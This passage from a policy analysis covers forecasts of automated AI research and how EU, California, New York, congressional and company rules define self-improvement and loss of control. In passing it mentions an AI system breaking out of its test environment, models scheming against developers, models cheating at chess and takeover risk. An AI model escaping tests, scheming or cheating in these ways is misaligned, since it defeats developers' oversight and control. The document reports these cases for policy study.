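Five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made their forecasts much earlier and named the assessment as their biggest single reason. The team, from the AI Futures Project, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, the team member who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance before 2029. The team also puts the chance of AI that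 beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Their starting point is that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. That is close to what METR's own figures imply. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
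| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, limited to runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the extra progress, the starting figure drops to about 1.5 or less.

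The full model gives the earliest date and needs the most caution. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated runs in which the speed-up happened, but a model that was wrong about the present may also be wrong about the future. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

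Others drew different conclusions from the same assessment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks they should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies described their own progress. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause.

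These forecasts are about laboratories. In July, Clune told Der Spiegel there was a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. His figures may differ from the November forecast partly because of different opinions and newer evidence, but Schlak asked him about systems that improve themselves, while the November forecast was about replacing a company's researchers.

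### The danger of understating progress

Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, warned in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that researchers who study language systems often play down their field's successes in reaction to hype. He argued that this produces false claims about what the best systems can't do. Researchers who make such claims lose credibility, which they need when they warn about present harms such as biased CV screening. They also leave people unprepared for the much larger effects that later systems could have.

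One of his examples is a 2017 study in which added sentences confused the reading-comprehension systems of the time. Later papers kept citing it as evidence of a weakness in language systems generally, even after much better models had appeared. The claim that "language models can't self-correct", with the "yet" left out, follows the same pattern.

Debunking could also lead researchers to discount the evidence from 2026. Someone who has learned that GPT-4's 21-point gain depended on a low baseline may assume that METR's estimate will shrink in the same way. How many researchers reason like this is unknown. The estimate deserves the same checks, but a mistake in a 2023 blog post is not evidence about how fast a company's research moves three years later.

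Forecasters have erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, the team judged that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz advises making only plans that can succeed whether or not superhuman AI arrives in 2027.

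## Effects on policymakers' threat models

Lawmakers' ideas about self-improving AI come mainly from company executives, expert warnings and accidents at AI companies. When lawmakers give reasons for their rules, they hardly ever draw on the early papers on self-critique and self-training or the viral stories about them. Even so, "self-improve" now appears in an EU code and "recursively self-improving AI" in an amendment in the US Congress, though the two phrases describe different dangers.

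### Rules in the EU, California and New York

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. It lists 14 capabilities that could be sources of risk. One item covers "capabilities to self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment", and the next covers "capabilities to automate AI research and development". The code therefore includes both threat models, a single system that improves itself and a laboratory that uses AI to speed up its research.

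Signatories must assess four specified risks. Both capabilities are relevant mainly to one of them, loss of control, which the code defines as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If a company's research runs twice as fast but its staff stay in charge, that doesn't meet the definition. Signatories must also consider wider risks, such as concentration of power, so a careful company could still include acceleration, but the code leaves that decision to the company.

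The code's glossary defines "deception" and "near miss" but not "self-improve", so a model that corrects its own draft could arguably qualify. The loose wording does little harm here because the code only calls for companies to take the capability into account, but it would matter much more in a ban. The list cites articles of the AI Act and no research.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In that incident, a model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The definition, as recorded in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI laws, does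 not mention self-improvement.

The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. The state can therefore learn about a dangerous model that the public has never seen. But the law does not require developers to report how much of their research AI is doing or how fast the models are improving.

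The summaries are also confidential. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), lists confidentiality among the changes that answered the bill's opponents, along with dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030. From 2027, a state department will review each year how the law defines the models and companies it covers, but not how it defines catastrophic risk, so the review won't prompt anyone to ask whether that definition should include accelerated research.

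New York's RAISE Act originally set a different threshold, covering "critical harm" to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from weapons or a model's autonomous conduct, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts, and it takes effect in January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that New York and California now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. Both states regulate the resulting harm, whether or not self-improvement contributed to it.

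### The proposals of 2026

Members of Congress have been more explicit. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a Human Control Over AI Act that would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan, relying on a CNBC report on Khanna's summary. Khanna said he had based the plan on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR, rather than on what AI executives wanted.

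What such a ban would cover depends on how it defines self-improvement, and AI companies don't agree on a definition. Under the broadest, which counts any contribution by AI, the ban would stop programmers from using a model to help write the code for its successor. It could also cover experiments like those of the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who has tried to get models to train and improve new ones. John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, told the AP in the story Fortune carried that such efforts had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Under the narrowest definition, which counts only fully autonomous work, the ban would not apply to Anthropic while people still supervise Claude's research.

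Despite its title, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is about laboratories. It would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how well AI systems can develop later models on their own. Evaluators could ask companies for internal figures, including estimates of the work AI completes without human review (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Whitesides, a Democrat, calls this an "authority to request". His Republican co-sponsor, Pat Harrigan, stresses that participation stays voluntary and that the bill creates no new mandates (Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan, *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI*, 2026). A company could presumably avoid these requests by not signing a testing agreement.

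A third approach defines the threat by a system's abilities, regardless of how it acquired them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a ban on systems that equal or surpass people's mental abilities in "a broad range" of areas. This avoids defining a self-improvement loop, but "a broad range" is no easier to define.

Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* has the least careful wording. It lists "recursively self-improving AI" as an indicator of a system's "ambition", alongside hacking and verifiable deception, and so confuses a method with a motive. The Darwin Gödel Machine was partly recursive, but it edited its code because people had written a program that made it do so.

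Policymakers who accept the laboratory threat model disagree about how to respond to it. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told the Trump administration in a May letter that the most meaningful threshold so far might be AI that outperforms people at making breakthroughs in AI. He wrote that such systems could bring "rapid and self-reinforcing improvements" and that "America must reach this threshold before the PRC". The letter, published in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), also raises the problem of keeping such systems under control, but it cites no studies. Khanna fears much the same development and would forbid it until safeguards exist.

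### What lawmakers cite

The footnotes in the California committee's analysis show where its picture of the danger came from. The committee cites a 2009 New York Times article for the idea that an advanced AI could create its own successor. It cites a post by Sam Altman of OpenAI, a web page collecting chief executives' predictions, and the AI 2027 scenario for how soon human-level AI might arrive. It also cites a sceptical Times article from 2025.

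Its staff did use research on other dangers, citing a paper on models that scheme against their developers, a study of chatbots and pandemic pathogens, and Anthropic's own report on Claude 4. For a study of models that cheat at chess, they cite Time magazine instead of the paper. They also write that chatbots "make up 50% of all internet activity", citing a Forbes article with a headline about "bots". Bots include every kind of automated program, such as search engine crawlers, and most of them don't chat. This is the same kind of broadening as in the GPT-4 headline, and here it reached a legislature, though it concerned a different subject and the bill didn't depend on it.

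Senator Bernie Sanders's draft bill to halt the building of data centres relies even more on famous names. The findings in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) consist of statements and plans by executives and scientists, along with open letters. They mention Mark Zuckerberg in connection with the size of a data centre in Louisiana, but omit his claim that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, which would have supported the bill well.

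Accidents have prompted several proposals. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that a bill to let the government order AI models shut down came days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models. Whitesides, the bill's sponsor, also pointed to an incident in which an AI system broke out of its test environment. But he presented the bill as a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development.

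### Did viral stories reach Congress?

One viral post clearly affected policymakers' threat models. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). The post was not about a self-improvement paper or a benchmark score.

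Its effect had limits. Republican leaders gave no sign of urgency, and the House had four working days left before the November election. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI because it would save other members' staff from learning the subject.

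Sen. Bernie Sanders has cited news coverage as a reason for action. "Nearly every day, there is a frightening new story", he said in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Headlines probably had some influence on him, but the quote doesn't show that any particular story about self-improvement did.

Newsletters for officials can add their own exaggeration. Citing an Anthropic blog post, Axios' *AI+ Government* told readers that AI "soon" would "be able to advance itself without human involvement". The post appears to be *When AI builds itself*, which did not treat full recursive self-improvement as inevitable.

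Some legislators hear from researchers directly. Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, according to a report published beforehand (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Two weeks later Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, testified to a Senate subcommittee that the leading companies plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. He put the chance of success by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

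Kokotajlo also told the senators that "almost all the code is written by AIs" at such companies. That is more than Anthropic's published figure for merged code, but close to its executives' wider estimate. He added that the companies were only starting to train AI for the whole research process, a distinction that headlines often omit.

These examples suggest that a dramatic statement by an insider, or an accident, moves lawmakers more than a paper does, though they don't measure how legislators learn about AI. In the EU, the difficulty may be a lack of time. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned about this in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They said urgent deadlines kept the AI Office's staff so busy that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for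 the office.

### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies' safety policies define the danger more precisely than any of these laws. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each had two thresholds for AI research.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
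| Anthropic | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company | A model can dramatically speed up AI progress | Stricter security, and at the lower level a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are under control |
| OpenAI | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | AI research is fully automated, or a new model generation takes a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Stricter security at the lower level, and a halt to development at the higher one until adequate safeguards exist |
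| Google DeepMind | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | A model can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | Stronger protection for the weights |

Some of these thresholds measure whether AI can do a job and others measure the pace of progress, so the same facts can trigger one policy and not another. A company improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, would probably pass Google DeepMind's lower threshold but would fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's higher threshold.

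By November 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applied if the company either observed or expected the speed-up. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

A headline announcing that Anthropic's AI had crossed a self-improvement threshold would leave out that reason, and readers would probably imagine a model passing a test. The statement was still more than a prediction, because METR's earlier review of the company's August risk report also supported it.

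The EU code also gives expectations a formal role. Its preamble asks companies to extrapolate research trends when they identify risks. Companies must also estimate when a model of theirs will exceed the highest risk level their models have reached so far. They can give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

### What a badly aimed rule would catch

Policymakers with the wrong threat model can regulate harmless work while missing the danger. The table compares five possible triggers.

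| Trigger | Routine training on a model's own output | A human-led laboratory at twice its old pace |
|---|---|---|
| A model's output improves the same model | Caught | Caught, along with almost every other developer |
| AI improves itself with no person involved | Missed | Missed |
| AI matches people across many fields | Missed | Missed until the models get that far |
| A foreseeable incident with mass harm | Missed | Missed until such harm is foreseeable |
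| AI's share of research, or the pace of progress | Missed | Caught, if the figures are honest |

"Missed" is the right result for the first column. The first trigger would cover PaLM's training on its own answers and most training of reasoning models. Developers also use a model's critiques of its own drafts to make its replies less harmful, so the rule could obstruct safety work. SB 53 avoids this by applying only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The 7-billion-parameter model in SEAL's main experiment is far too small to be covered.

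A size limit leaves other gaps. SB 53 applies to whoever trains a frontier model, so it would not cover a company that only builds a self-editing scaffold around someone else's model, as Sakana AI did. The drafters of the EU code's safety chapter worried instead about covering too many companies. They wrote it for about 5 to 15, but the AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years.

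A laboratory can easily avoid the second trigger, a fully autonomous loop. If AI agents propose 1,000 experiments a week and one researcher spends a minute approving each, the approvals take less than 17 hours, and the laboratory can truthfully report that a person approved every step. The Monitoring Act's figure for work done "without human review" has the same weakness unless it also records what the review involved.

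Measuring the pace of progress fits the laboratory threat model best, but it is a poor basis for a ban. If a law set the limit at twice the old pace, METR's main estimate for Anthropic would fall just below it, while other reasonable analyses of the same data would fall on either side. Legal disputes over which analysis to use could outlast the limit's relevance. A requirement to report the figures and explain the method could work despite that uncertainty, because compliance wouldn't depend on a single number.

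Reporting is also difficult because companies hold the data. SB 53 lets them remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as confidentiality allows and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether this would cover a company that understated how much its research had sped up, because the law does not treat faster research as a catastrophic risk in itself.

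### Acting before the evidence is settled

The California committee quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, on an "evidence dilemma". Early measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared, particularly if AI abilities improve suddenly.

Legislation is slow, which favours acting early. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, about 18 months later. An AI company working at twice its old pace for that long would make three years' progress at the earlier rate before a similar law applied. If the feedback loop is strong, the useful time to act is before anyone can prove it. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, also treats the potential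 threat from automated AI research as too urgent for Congress to put off.

One argument for waiting is that forecasts in this field have been wrong in both directions within a single year, and a definition written into law is hard to change. Harrigan also doesn't want strict rules to get in the way of innovation, and Banks fears that heavy-handed rules would give up the American lead over China. Salvaggio raises a technical reason to wait, questioning whether gains on checkable tasks extend to the rest of AI research.

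How much evidence a rule needs depends on what it costs. Suppose a rule costs C, the harm it addresses would cost L, and the rule would prevent a share e of that harm. The rule is worth having if the probability of the harm is above

p = C / (e × L)

Suppose a hypothetical harm would amount to 1,000 units. A monitoring rule that costs 1 unit and prevents a tenth of the harm is worthwhile if the probability of the harm is above 1%. A ban that costs 100 units and prevents half of the harm is worthwhile only if the probability is above 20%. Someone who puts the probability at 5% should therefore support the monitoring rule and oppose the ban.

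Real rules have no such precise numbers, and monitoring prevents nothing unless someone acts on the findings. A ban may also do more harm than it appears to if it sends research to countries without one. To limit that harm, Khanna's summary calls for the administration to pursue enforceable international agreements and targeted export controls.
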